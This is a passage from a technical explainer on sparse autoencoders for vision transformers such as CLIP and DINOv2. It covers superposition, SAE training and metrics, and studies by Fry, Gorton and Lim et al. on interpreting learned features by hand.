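# Sparse autoencoders on vision models, and the problem of explaining thousands of learned features

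## What a sparse autoencoder extracts from a vision model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one. In a vision model, these activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces when it processes an image. Few of the numbers mean much to a person on their own. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Each dictionary entry, together with its direction, is called a feature, though some papers call it a latent, concept or neuron. Researchers hope that a feature corresponds to something recognisable in images, such as blue feathers or sand.

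Training an SAE takes little compute compared with training the vision model, but working out what the SAE's features respond to is laborious, because there may be tens of thousands of them and none are labeled.

### From pixels to a residual stream

SAE studies of images mostly use vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted this design from language models with few changes in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model first cuts the image into square patches of P by P pixels. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. The model flattens each patch into a row of pixel values and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce a fixed-width vector called a patch token. The width is 768 in the "Base" model and 1,024 in "Large".

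The model places one more vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. The class token represents no particular part of the image. It starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers, and its final state serves as a summary of the whole image. The model also adds a learned position vector to each token to mark where each patch sits in the image.

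Then come the layers, 12 of them in Base. Each layer has two steps. Self-attention mixes information between tokens, and a small two-layer network (an MLP) then processes every token separately. Neither step overwrites the token. Leaving out some normalisation, the update is

$$z' = \text{attention}(z) + z, \qquad z'' = \text{MLP}(z') + z'$$

so each token is a running total to which layer after layer adds something. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. It is the usual place to collect activations for an SAE: pick a layer, and read off one vector per token.

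A patch token late in the network describes more than its own square of the image, because attention spans the whole image in every layer. The vector at a patch of grass, for example, may well carry information about a cow next to it.

### What CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 learn from

The content of the vectors depends on the training task, since the architecture alone does not determine it. Three families of model appear often in the SAE literature.

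Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders, one for images and one for text, that output vectors in a shared space. A batch of N image-text pairs allows N² pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N, which number more than a billion at CLIP's batch size of 32,768. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The finished model can sort images into categories it was not trained on by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of the category names.

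SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, is trained on the same matching task as CLIP but with a different loss. CLIP's loss compares each image's match with its own text against its match with the other texts in the batch. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) instead treated every image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. They did this mostly for efficiency. The new loss did clearly better at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the gap closed as batches grew. A later version, *SigLIP 2* (2025), adds captioning and two tasks that need no text, self-distillation and the prediction of masked parts. SigLIP matters here because some current vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model, use it as the encoder. Google's Gemma 3, for example, uses a SigLIP variant that turns each image into 4,096 tokens.

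Meta's *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) was trained on 142 million images without any text. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Both receive crops of the same picture, and the student has to match the teacher's output at the class token. In a second task, the student sees an image with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's output at those positions. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's earlier weights. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what is in an image, so training on text limits what a model retains, especially pixel-level detail. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) scaled up the approach and added a fix for patch-level outputs that degrade over long training runs.

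### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some units in a vision model can be understood individually, by finding out what makes each one respond. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to the early layers of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, where many neurons clearly detect curves and similar patterns. But many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

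The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because a strongly active feature looks like slight activity in the features it overlaps with. This interference stays low if most features are absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

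Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to understand completely. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When all features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and at −0.81 on the two far corners. A unit that zeroes negative values removes the negative interference but leaves the positive. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

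A further problem, even without superposition, is that the individual entries of the residual stream have no special status. One could apply an invertible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that read from them, which would change every entry but leave the model's behavior the same. It therefore makes little sense to look for the meaning of "entry 412". Interpreting the residual stream instead requires a method for finding meaningful directions in it.

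### The assumption underneath

All of this assumes that features are directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In Elhage and colleagues' version, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. If features 1, 2 and so on have strengths a₁, a₂, ... and directions d₁, d₂, ..., the vector is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ...

The linear representation hypothesis is an assumption, and its strongest form is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version (all features a network uses are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). It lists many counterexamples to the strong version, most of them from language models, such as days of the week and months of the year, which lie on a circle. One is from a vision model. The survey classes the representation of handwritten digits in the last layer of DINOv2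 as non-linear and organised around centroids. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some".

Lee and colleagues prefer each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data it is about. They also distinguish whether a property can be read off linearly from whether the network uses the corresponding direction, two questions that papers often conflate. They list SAEs among the methods that researchers justify by the hypothesis, often without testing it in the case they are studying. Lee and colleagues worry that, although the results still hold as observations, nobody can rule out that a non-linear method would have found something better.

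In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) state the assumption for vision SAEs as three conditions: the dictionary has many more directions than the space has dimensions, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few are active on any one input. They argue that an SAE can meet all three without its features matching anything a person would recognise. Training would not expose a mismatch either. If some property of images lay on a circle, for example, an SAE could still cover the circle with a handful of separate directions and reconstruct it tolerably well.

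### The autoencoder, step by step

The current method came out of work on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presented it as a way to undo superposition using only unlabelled activations. In 2024, Fry was the first to apply it to CLIP's image encoder.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on patch tokens from CLIP and DINOv2. For an activation vector x with d entries, their SAE computes

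$$h = W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}$$
$$f = \text{ReLU}(h)$$
$$\hat{x} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset, which starts out as the average activation, and takes the dot product of the result with each of n learned vectors, where n is much larger than d. It then adds a bias to each dot product to get n scores. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, which gives the feature activations. The third line is the decoder. It multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, which is one column of the matrix W_dec, then sums the results and adds the offset back. The columns of W_dec together form the dictionary.

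Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. It would not be a useful guide on its own, because with more features than dimensions there are endless ways to reconstruct x perfectly, and nearly all of them use a great many features at once. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the activations multiplied by λ, so it favors solutions with low total activation. Stevens and colleagues also reset every column of W_dec to length 1 after each update, because otherwise the SAE could keep the penalty small by using tiny activations and very long columns.

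A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the person training it chooses the number of active features directly. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the image encoders of two vision-language models. A fixed k is a bit rigid for images, since a patch of clear sky presumably needs fewer features than a patch of crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the highest n × k activations across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs get more than k features and others fewer.

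### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an activation with only two entries, x = (1.2, 1.6), and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same three vectors, with all biases at zero. The scores are the dot products:

- first feature: 1.2
- second feature: 1.6
- third feature: 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0

A TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only the third feature, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly x. Plain ReLU keeps all three features because their scores are all positive, and the decoder returns (1.2, 0) + (0, 1.6) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2.4, 3.2). This is twice x, because the first two contributions already add up to x and the third adds x again.

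So a ReLU SAE cannot simply use its dictionary as its encoder. A bias of −1.6 on each of the first two features would silence them for this x, but it would also silence the first feature on the input (1, 0), where that feature is exactly right. This is one reason to learn the encoder vectors separately from the directions. TopK avoids this problem. On (1, 0) the scores are 1, 0 and 0.6, so it keeps only the first feature, and the reconstruction is again exact.

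In the same example, activations of (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2.0) both reconstruct x perfectly, but they sum to 2.8 and 2.0, so the L1 penalty favours the second, which uses only one feature. The penalty also shrinks that feature's activation below its correct value. If only the third feature is active, at strength a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2, a little below the correct value of 2. TopK avoids this bias because it has no L1 term.

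### Size, sparsity and dead features

Four quantities turn up in nearly every description of an SAE.

The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the width of the activation vector. Stevens and colleagues used a factor of 32 on a model of width 768, which gives 24,576 features.

L0 is the average number of features active on one input. In the toy example it is 1 with TopK and 3 with plain ReLU. When people call an SAE "sparse", they mean that its L0 is low. But a count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so Stevens and colleagues trained with L1 and considered L0 when choosing between SAEs.

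Explained variance, or R², measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. It is 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean. Raising R² usually requires more active features, which raises L0. For example, the toy TopK SAE has no single direction that matches the vector (1, 1), so it returns (0.84, 1.12), with a squared error of 0.04. A fourth direction would remove the error, as would a second active feature with the right strengths. Reconstructions with equal error can also differ in how much they disturb the model's output. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study of language models, found that at the same sparsity and squared error, reconstructions from TopK disturbed the output less than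 those from other activation functions.

Dead features are dictionary entries that never become active. With ReLU, this happens when a feature's score is negative on every input, which makes both its activation and the training signal that might have changed it zero. In practice, researchers must choose how long a feature can stay inactive before they count it as dead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used 10 million tokens, or about 51,000 images for a vision model with 196 patches per image. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes resampling, which restarts dead features in directions where the reconstruction is poor. TopK SAEs usually add a loss term computed from the dead features alone, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that this removes almost all of them. Because dead features have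 nothing to interpret, a dictionary's nominal size can overstate how many useful features it contains.

None of the four numbers measures what a feature represents. Stevens and colleagues chose their λ and learning rate "qualitatively by inspecting discovered features", so they relied on human judgment even before anyone began interpreting the finished dictionary.

### A numbered list without names

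When training ends, the researcher has W_dec, a matrix with 24,576 columns of 768 numbers each, in arbitrary order. Training uses no labels and gives the features no names, so Stevens and colleagues refer to each feature by model, dictionary size and position, as in CLIP-24K/6909.

The usual first step is to look at a feature's top-activating images. Researchers run a collection of images through the vision model and the SAE, then pick out the handful that activate the feature most strongly. Ferrando and colleagues use the top five. The collection is very often ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

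An SAE trained on patch tokens gives each feature a separate activation at every patch, so ranking images by how strongly a feature responds requires combining these activations into one number per image. Taking the mean over patches, as Ferrando and colleagues do, favours features that cover much of the image, while taking the maximum favours small, intense responses. Suppose a feature reaches 10 on one of 196 patches in one image, 0.5 on half the patches in another, and is zero elsewhere. The first image ranks higher by maximum (10 against 0.5), but the second ranks higher by mean (0.25 against 0.05). SAEs trained on the class token avoid this choice because they produce one activation per feature for each image, but they don't show where in the image the feature responded.

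The CLIP feature CLIP-24K/6909 responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Stevens and colleagues looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found DINOv2-24K/9823, which was active on their Brazilian pictures, but its top-activating images from ImageNet showed lamps. They concluded that the feature does not reliably detect Brazil. They found no comparable country features in DINOv2, which they attributed to its training without text.

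A person looked at photographs to explain two of the roughly 49,000 features in the two dictionaries. In 2026, Ferrando and colleagues still described explaining such features without human intervention as an open challenge.

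## Fry (2024): features of CLIP's image encoder examined by hand

In *Towards Multimodal Interpretability*, Fry (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's image encoder and looked at photographs to work out what the SAE's features respond to. He did this as a project for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a research training program, and published it as a post on the forum LessWrong. The comments under the post contain some of the most useful analysis of the results.

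Fry used the large version of the encoder and took activations from the residual stream of a late layer, where he expected more abstract concepts. This was the 22nd of 24 layers, according to OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, the documentation for Stevens and colleagues' code. Fry kept only the class token because he wanted features that concern the whole image. The vectors are 1,024 wide and the expansion factor was 64, so the dictionary has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 features.

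The training images came from ImageNet-1k, which provides only about a million distinct activations at one class token per photograph. A commenter who works on language models was surprised that this was enough, since SAEs on even small language models are trained on roughly a thousand times as many. Fry replied that he had not even needed to adjust the settings much.

The finished SAE had an L0 of 26, meaning that an average image activates 26 features, or 0.04 percent of the dictionary. It explained 86 percent of the variance, a figure Fry called "definitely lower than I would like".

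### Sixteen images per feature

Fry built a public web app, SAE Explorer, that displays a grid of the 16 top-activating images for any feature. Reading a feature means looking at the grid and deciding what the pictures have in common. Some of the features he picked out:

- France: the pictures include the national football team's kit and a Dassault Rafale fighter jet.
- The First World War era: among the images are a biplane and the ocean liner *Kronprinzessin Cecilie*.
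- Animals eating other animals.
- Doctor Who: one image is of a penguin wearing the scarf of Tom Baker's Doctor.
- Rain: several of the pictures are of rain gauges.

He also found features for taxidermy, for mothers with babies, for pixelation, and for chromatic aberration (coloured fringes that a poor lens leaves along edges). ImageNet has no class for most of these, so the SAE can't have been copying its labels. For example, a label would give the species of an animal in a photograph but not that another animal is eating it.

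Reading the grids takes outside knowledge. Fry suggested that readers check the French pictures with an image search, since few people would otherwise know a Rafale from any other jet. In the grid for Italy, a photograph of a dog seems out of place unless the reader notices the watermark, a web address ending in .it. The grid also contains many ambulances. Fry attributed these to ImageNet, which has a class for ambulances but none for Italy, so Italian things appear mostly where another class happens to include them. That is probably right, but it requires a judgement about which shared property to ignore. The grid alone can't settle that, and another reader might have called the feature "Italian emergency vehicles".

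### Generating an image instead of finding one

Fry himself raised the concern that a feature might respond to something that merely accompanies the obvious subject in its top images. He tested a few features with feature visualisation, which generates an image by adjusting its pixels step by step to maximise the feature's activation. The image does not come from the dataset, so there is no reason for it to include things that only happen to occur together there.

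The post has four of these images, for tennis, border terriers, mushrooms, and birds on branches or in foliage. The tennis image contains rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP", for the Association of Tennis Professionals. The letters would be hard to explain if the feature responded only to, say, people in white on a green background.

This supports the interpretation of the tennis feature at high activations, but it doesn't show what the feature does at lower ones, because the method maximizes the activation. The sample of four features is also very small.

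Fry did not see a way to extend the examination by hand to the rest of the dictionary. He found that feature visualisation depended too much on its settings and took too much compute to work at scale, and he wanted automated text descriptions instead. He briefly tried to label features by comparing them with class names through CLIP's text encoder, but this did not work, although Rao and colleagues independently named features through that encoder at the same time. To score the descriptions, Fry suggested removing features from the model and measuring the effect in CLIP's shared image-text space.

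### Label entropy and the low-frequency cluster

Fry could compute a few statistics for every feature. One is frequency, the share of images on which the feature is active. He called this "sparsity", though a higher value means a less sparse feature. Another is the mean activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the average over only those images where the feature is active.

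The third is label entropy, a measure of how widely a feature's activation is spread over class labels. Lim and colleagues, who credit the measure to Fry, write it out as follows. Take a feature's top-activating images and add up the activations within each class c to get a sum s_c. Then

$$p_c = \frac{s_c}{\sum_{c'} s_{c'}}, \qquad \text{label entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Suppose all 16 images activate the feature equally. If they are all border terriers, the label entropy is 0. If eight are border terriers and eight are mushrooms, it is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If all 16 come from different classes, it is log 16, or about 2.77, the maximum for 16 images.

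Low label entropy is a good sign, because a feature is unlikely to pick out one class among a thousand by accident, but high label entropy is ambiguous. The measure tracks agreement with ImageNet's categories, which is only part of what a person reading features cares about. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, and Fry noticed that his dog features had much higher label entropy than others because their top images mixed many breeds. A good feature for dogs in general, or for animals eating other animals, could score 2.77, and so could a feature that responds to nothing in particular.

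When Fry plotted all the features by these three statistics, they fell into two groups, separated most clearly by mean activation. The lower group contained almost the whole dictionary. Its features activated rarely and weakly, on images of seemingly random classes. The upper group was much smaller and contained most of the features worth examining.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) had described a similar "ultra-low density cluster" in an SAE on a small language model. Fry found that the features in his cluster also had encoder vectors pointing in almost the same direction, and concluded that the cluster represents a single feature.

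If two features share an encoder vector and differ only in bias, they respond to the same property with different thresholds, and the one with the lower threshold is active whenever the other is. With thousands of such near-copies, an ordinary image activates almost none of them, but an image far enough along the shared direction activates thousands at once.

Fry found such an image with a second SAE, which had an expansion factor of 16 and therefore 16,384 features. The average image activated about 26 features, but this one activated 6,458, or 39 percent of the dictionary. *Open Source Replication and Commentary*, which repeated part of Bricken and colleagues' work on a language model, reports a more extreme case, in which one input activated 95 percent of the ultra-rare features.

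Nobody seems to have a full explanation for the cluster. Fry took its size as a sign that his expansion factor was too high, but the SAE with a quarter as many features gave very similar results. He also suspected that because more than one in ten ImageNet photographs is of a dog, a fairly small number of features could recover most of what CLIP represents on this dataset, leaving the others unneeded. That may explain the cluster's size, but it can't fully explain the cluster, since the language-model SAEs had it too. The guess in the comments on *Open Source Replication and Commentary* is that the cluster is an artefact of SAE training. But the shared direction was the same in runs that started from different random seeds, which is hard to reconcile with a pure artefact.

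Fry checked 524,288 images and found that none of the dictionary's 65,536 features was dead. Nearly all of them belonged to the cluster, however, so the number of distinct things that needed a name was a small fraction of the dictionary's size, which can't be seen from the count of dead features.

Later work also gives reason to distrust rare, weak features. Lim and colleagues found a large group of them in their SAE on CLIP, and many of those with high label entropy were uninterpretable. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* describes SAEs with 4,096 features, each trained with five random seeds. Agreement between the runs was 0.92 over the 512 features that contributed most to reconstruction but only 0.16 over all the features, so the features that contributed less varied much more from run to run.

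### Chosen examples and the guessing game

Fry's post covers about twenty of the 65,536 features, and he described them as a small number of favourites. A dictionary of mostly meaningless features would probably still contain twenty good ones, so favourites can't show how common good features are. A feature drawn at random from this dictionary would almost certainly have come from the cluster.

The web app also had a game in which the player sees which features are active on a hidden image and has to guess what the image is. One commenter thought Fry had given the game too little emphasis, and argued that it was the only interpretability result in the post that nobody could dismiss as cherry-picked, because the image determines which features the player sees. If the top features of arbitrary images are readable, Fry has not just picked out the readable ones. Fry agreed that he should have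 presented the game as a result.

The game is a fair answer to part of the worry about cherry-picking. It samples features in proportion to how often they are prominent on an image, and this is arguably the right sample for understanding what CLIP does with ordinary photographs. But it leaves out features that are never among the strongest, which are most of the dictionary. A correct guess is also weak evidence about any single feature, because a player who sees one feature for tennis and four that make no sense will still guess tennis. Fry gave no tally of right and wrong guesses, so readers have to play the game themselves to judge how well it works.

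### Are the features just neurons?

Earlier interpretability work on vision models had mostly studied individual neurons, so Fry checked whether the SAE's features simply duplicated MLP neurons. Each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream along its own output vector. For every SAE feature outside the low-frequency cluster, Fry computed the cosine similarity between the feature's encoder vector and each neuron's output vector, and kept the largest value.

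Even a random direction will slightly resemble some neuron, so he repeated the calculation with random vectors as a baseline and got maxima between 0.08 and 0.14. That is about the expected range, since the cosine of two random directions in 1,024 dimensions is typically about 1/√1024 ≈ 0.03 away from zero, and the largest of a few thousand such values should be three or four times that.

About half the features had a cosine similarity above 0.14 with at least one neuron, and most of these were aligned with fewer than five. The other half were no closer to any neuron than a random vector would be, or were further away. Fry called the analysis very crude. The threshold is generous, since a cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so a feature can count as "neuron aligned" and still be nearly perpendicular to every neuron. Fry was surprised to find no alignment with the MLPs of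 earlier layers.

Fry also compared the neurons with the SAE's features more directly, by eye. He generated top-activating images for every neuron in the MLP, and all the neurons appeared polysemantic, typically mixing three or four unrelated things. He judged them much less interpretable than the SAE's features. However, the comparison was not blind, and it compared all the neurons with features from the readable part of the dictionary.

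### A loss that fell when it should have risen

A common test of an SAE is to replace the model's original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much worse the output gets. Some degradation is normal because the reconstruction is imperfect, and here it misses 14 percent of the variance.

Fry tested the SAE using the loss that CLIP was trained on. He paired each ImageNet photograph with the caption "A photo of a" followed by its class name, and measured how well CLIP matched photographs to captions. The loss was 1.895 for the original model and 1.775 with the SAE inserted, where lower is better. The loss with the SAE fell below the original within the first 40,000 training activations, and Fry wrote that he did not know why.

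One commenter suggested that the reason was the narrowness of ImageNet. CLIP was trained on far more varied data, so its activations carry plenty of information that doesn't help tell ImageNet's classes apart. On this account, an SAE trained only on ImageNet learns the directions that matter there, and what it fails to reconstruct is mostly the irrelevant information.

Fry said he agreed, but then described a different mechanism. He suggested that CLIP's vectors for the 118 dog classes and the 18 primate classes are probably packed close together, so any random error in the reconstruction would push them slightly apart and make them easier to distinguish. He called this "very hand-wavy", and it does seem the weaker of the two explanations. Random error would separate two photographs of different terriers, but it wouldn't systematically move either one towards its own caption. Adding noise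 of the same size without the SAE could show which explanation is right.

Both explanations predict that the improvement would disappear on more varied images. Until someone shows otherwise, the lower loss is evidence only that the SAE keeps what CLIP needs to classify ImageNet photographs, not what CLIP represents in general.

Fry considered a much larger dataset the most important next step, but the one he wanted, LAION-400M, was unavailable at the time. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* later took this up with a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a collection of images and captions from the internet. It presents eight SAEs on different layers, each with 65,536 features and trained on all 257 tokens from each of 4.5 million images. It calls its findings preliminary. One is that layer 20 appears to have more monosemantic features than layer 22, which earlier work usually used.

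### The missing curve detectors of InceptionV1

Nobody knows beforehand whether an SAE should find a feature like "France". Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, also examined features by eye, but in a network where earlier researchers had left a specific gap in the known curve detectors.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so each layer produces a grid of activation vectors, one per position. Each of the network's curve-detecting neurons prefers curves in one orientation. Together they cover much of the circle, but some orientations had no neuron that responded to them. It would be odd for a network to detect curves at most angles but not at the ones in between. Superposition could explain the gaps, because the network may represent the missing orientations through combinations of neurons.

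Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers, with expansion factors between 2 and 8. She sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most of the others are background. She trained the SAEs on 5 billion activations, counting repeats.

To test whether features detected curves, she used artificial images of curves in many orientations and sizes, following the earlier work on the neurons. This gives each feature a tuning curve, a plot of its response against orientation. Some features closely matched the known curve-detecting neurons. Others filled several gaps in the neurons' coverage, responding most strongly at orientations where no neuron did.

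This is stronger evidence than a grid of photographs. The gaps were known in advance, the stimuli cover the orientations systematically, and the response is a number that does not depend on anyone's judgment of what the pictures have in common. However, the method only works for properties that researchers can vary in small, exact steps. They can rotate a curve by ten degrees, but they cannot make a similar series of images for France or the 1950s.

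Neuron 359 in the layer called mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, which earlier researchers had suspected was a case of superposition. An SAE can separate the two orientations by combining the neuron with others. In a made-up example, a second neuron responds to curves in the first orientation and to something unrelated, and both neurons have an activation of 1 when they respond and 0 otherwise. A feature that adds the two activations and subtracts 1.5 gets 0.5 for the first orientation and −0.5 for the second, which ReLU sets to zero.

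Gorton's SAE found separate features for the two curves, but also a third that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This fits her suspicion. It also means that whether a person finds a "double curve" feature in the dictionary depends partly on the L1 penalty.

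She also chose photographs more carefully than Fry did. A feature can look cleaner in its top-activating images than it really is, so she divided the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images at random from each. With this method, some neurons that had been hard to interpret split into sensible features. One that earlier researchers could not categorise split into features for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast and more complex line patterns. Another, which responded most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

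Gorton called the paper a very early report. She believed her examples were representative but did not try to demonstrate it. InceptionV1's later layers divide into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and to save compute she trained the SAEs on only one branch of each such layer, assuming that a feature would stay within a branch. Further experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches. Curve detectors are among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in the branch she used. The curve detectors she found remain valid, but the SAEs would have missed other features in those layers.

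*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) followed up on the question of branches. It recommends using automated interpretability and dashboards that display all the features at once to understand the network as a whole.

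## Lim et al. (2025): locating features in image patches and following them through adaptation

Fry kept only the class token, so his features describe whole photographs and give no location. Lim and colleagues trained an SAE on the patch tokens as well, in a paper that appeared in December 2024 and then at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used this SAE, called PatchSAE, to show where in an image a feature responds and to study whether adapting CLIP to a new task gives it new features or changes how it uses its old ones.

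### PatchSAE

The vision model is the Base version of CLIP's image encoder with 16 × 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16). Lim and colleagues took the activations of all 197 tokens of each image, including the class token, from the residual stream after the 11th of the 12 layers. With an expansion factor of 64, the dictionary has 768 × 64 = 49,152 features. The SAE is a plain one with ReLU and an L1 penalty. They trained it on roughly 500 million activation vectors from 2.6 million ImageNet samples, about two passes through the dataset. The same SAE processes every token, so a feature means the same thing at every position.

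Lim et al. began with Fry's settings and changed one thing at a time. Using all tokens instead of only the class token raised L0 from 25 to 149 and the squared error from 0.0009 to 0.0025. They also reproduced Fry's odd result that CLIP's loss improves when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. With PatchSAE, the loss fell from 1.962 to 1.885 after layer 11, fell less after layer 8 (2.063 to 2.034), and did not fall after layer 5. The reconstruction error also shrinks from layer 11 to layer 8 to layer 5, which fits both explanations of Fry's result, because both attribute the improvement to reconstruction errors.

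The layers also differ in what their features respond to. On a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top three features at layer 11 represent the bridge, while those at layers 5 and 8 respond to its triangular shape. The top features at layer 2 are harder to interpret and mostly reflect the single patch being inspected.

### From patches to images and classes

An activation for every feature at every token is far too much to read, so Lim and colleagues reduce it by counting. Let $h_{i,j}[s]$ be the activation of feature s at token j of image i. They call the feature active there if this value exceeds a threshold τ, which they set to 0.2. Then

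$$a_{i,j}[s] = \mathbb{1}(h_{i,j}[s] > \tau), \qquad a_i[s] = \sum_j a_{i,j}[s]$$

$$a_c[s] = \sum_{i \in I_c} a_i[s], \qquad a_D[s] = \sum_{i \in D} a_i[s]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The image activation $a_i[s]$ is therefore the number of tokens at which the feature is active, from 0 to 197. The class activation $a_c[s]$ adds these counts over all images of class c, and the dataset activation $a_D[s]$ adds them over the whole dataset. If a feature is active on 40, 25 and 0 tokens in the three images of a class, its class activation is 65.

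Counting ignores how far an activation exceeds the threshold. In the earlier example, one image activated a feature at 10 on a single patch and another activated it at 0.5 on half the patches. Their counts are 1 and 98, so counting favours large areas even more than the mean does. A feature for something small, like a dog's nose, will rarely rank near the top for a class, however strongly it activates. For the grids of top-activating images, Lim and colleagues ranked by the mean instead.

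To make a segmentation mask, Lim et al. multiply the pixels of each patch by the feature's activation at that patch. Patches where the feature is inactive turn black, and the others stay visible. The mask has only 14 × 14 squares, so its outlines are blocky. It shows where the feature is active, but later experiments confirm that a different part of the image may have caused the activation.

As an example, Lim and colleagues compare two images labeled "hen" that differ in style and background. They listed the ten features with the highest counts for each image, and from these lists they picked three features they could interpret. One is active in both images, in the regions that show the hen. The other two, for yellow and for a net, are each active in only one image. Comparing the lists separates what the images share from what differs between them, but most of the features in the lists remain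 unexplained.

### Four statistics for choosing features

Inspecting all 49,152 grids of photographs is impractical, so Lim and colleagues used four statistics to choose which features to examine. The first two are frequency and mean activation. They treat a high mean activation as a sign that a feature is meaningful, whereas a high frequency can indicate either a common concept or noise. The third is Fry's label entropy.

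The fourth, label standard deviation, addresses a weakness of label entropy that Fry had noticed with his dog features. ImageNet numbers its classes, and related classes often have nearby numbers. Lim and colleagues take the standard deviation of these numbers over a feature's top-activating images. A general dog feature has high label entropy but a low standard deviation, whereas a feature for the color blue has high values of both. The 118 dog classes are numbered consecutively, so images spread evenly over them have a standard deviation of about 34, compared with about 289 for images spread evenly over all 1,000 classes. The measure should work less well for man-made objects, because the standard numbering lists most of them alphabetically, which puts acoustic guitars far from electric ones.

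Lim and colleagues warn that the statistics "do not ensure the interpretability of the latents". Interpretable features were more common among those that activated both often and strongly. Within that group, features with low label entropy tended to represent a specific class, and those with high label entropy a shared style. Some features, including ones for Christmas and teeth, respond both to a thing and to the written word for it. Lim and colleagues found this by looking at the features themselves, because none of the four statistics would reveal it.

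Lim et al. also checked some features on datasets the SAE was not trained on. A feature for hockey and skating had low activations on flower and pet datasets, and its top images there showed no clear pattern. Its activations were higher on a dataset of food photographs, where its top images included one with a hockey game in the background and one with a game character on roller skates.

### Keeping and removing features

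Top-activating images can't show whether CLIP uses a feature. To find out, Lim and colleagues replaced layer 11's output with the SAE's reconstruction, as in Fry's test, and measured how often CLIP chose the right ImageNet class. They inserted a mask between the SAE's encoder and decoder. The mask is a list of 49,152 ones and zeros that keeps some features and sets the rest to zero.

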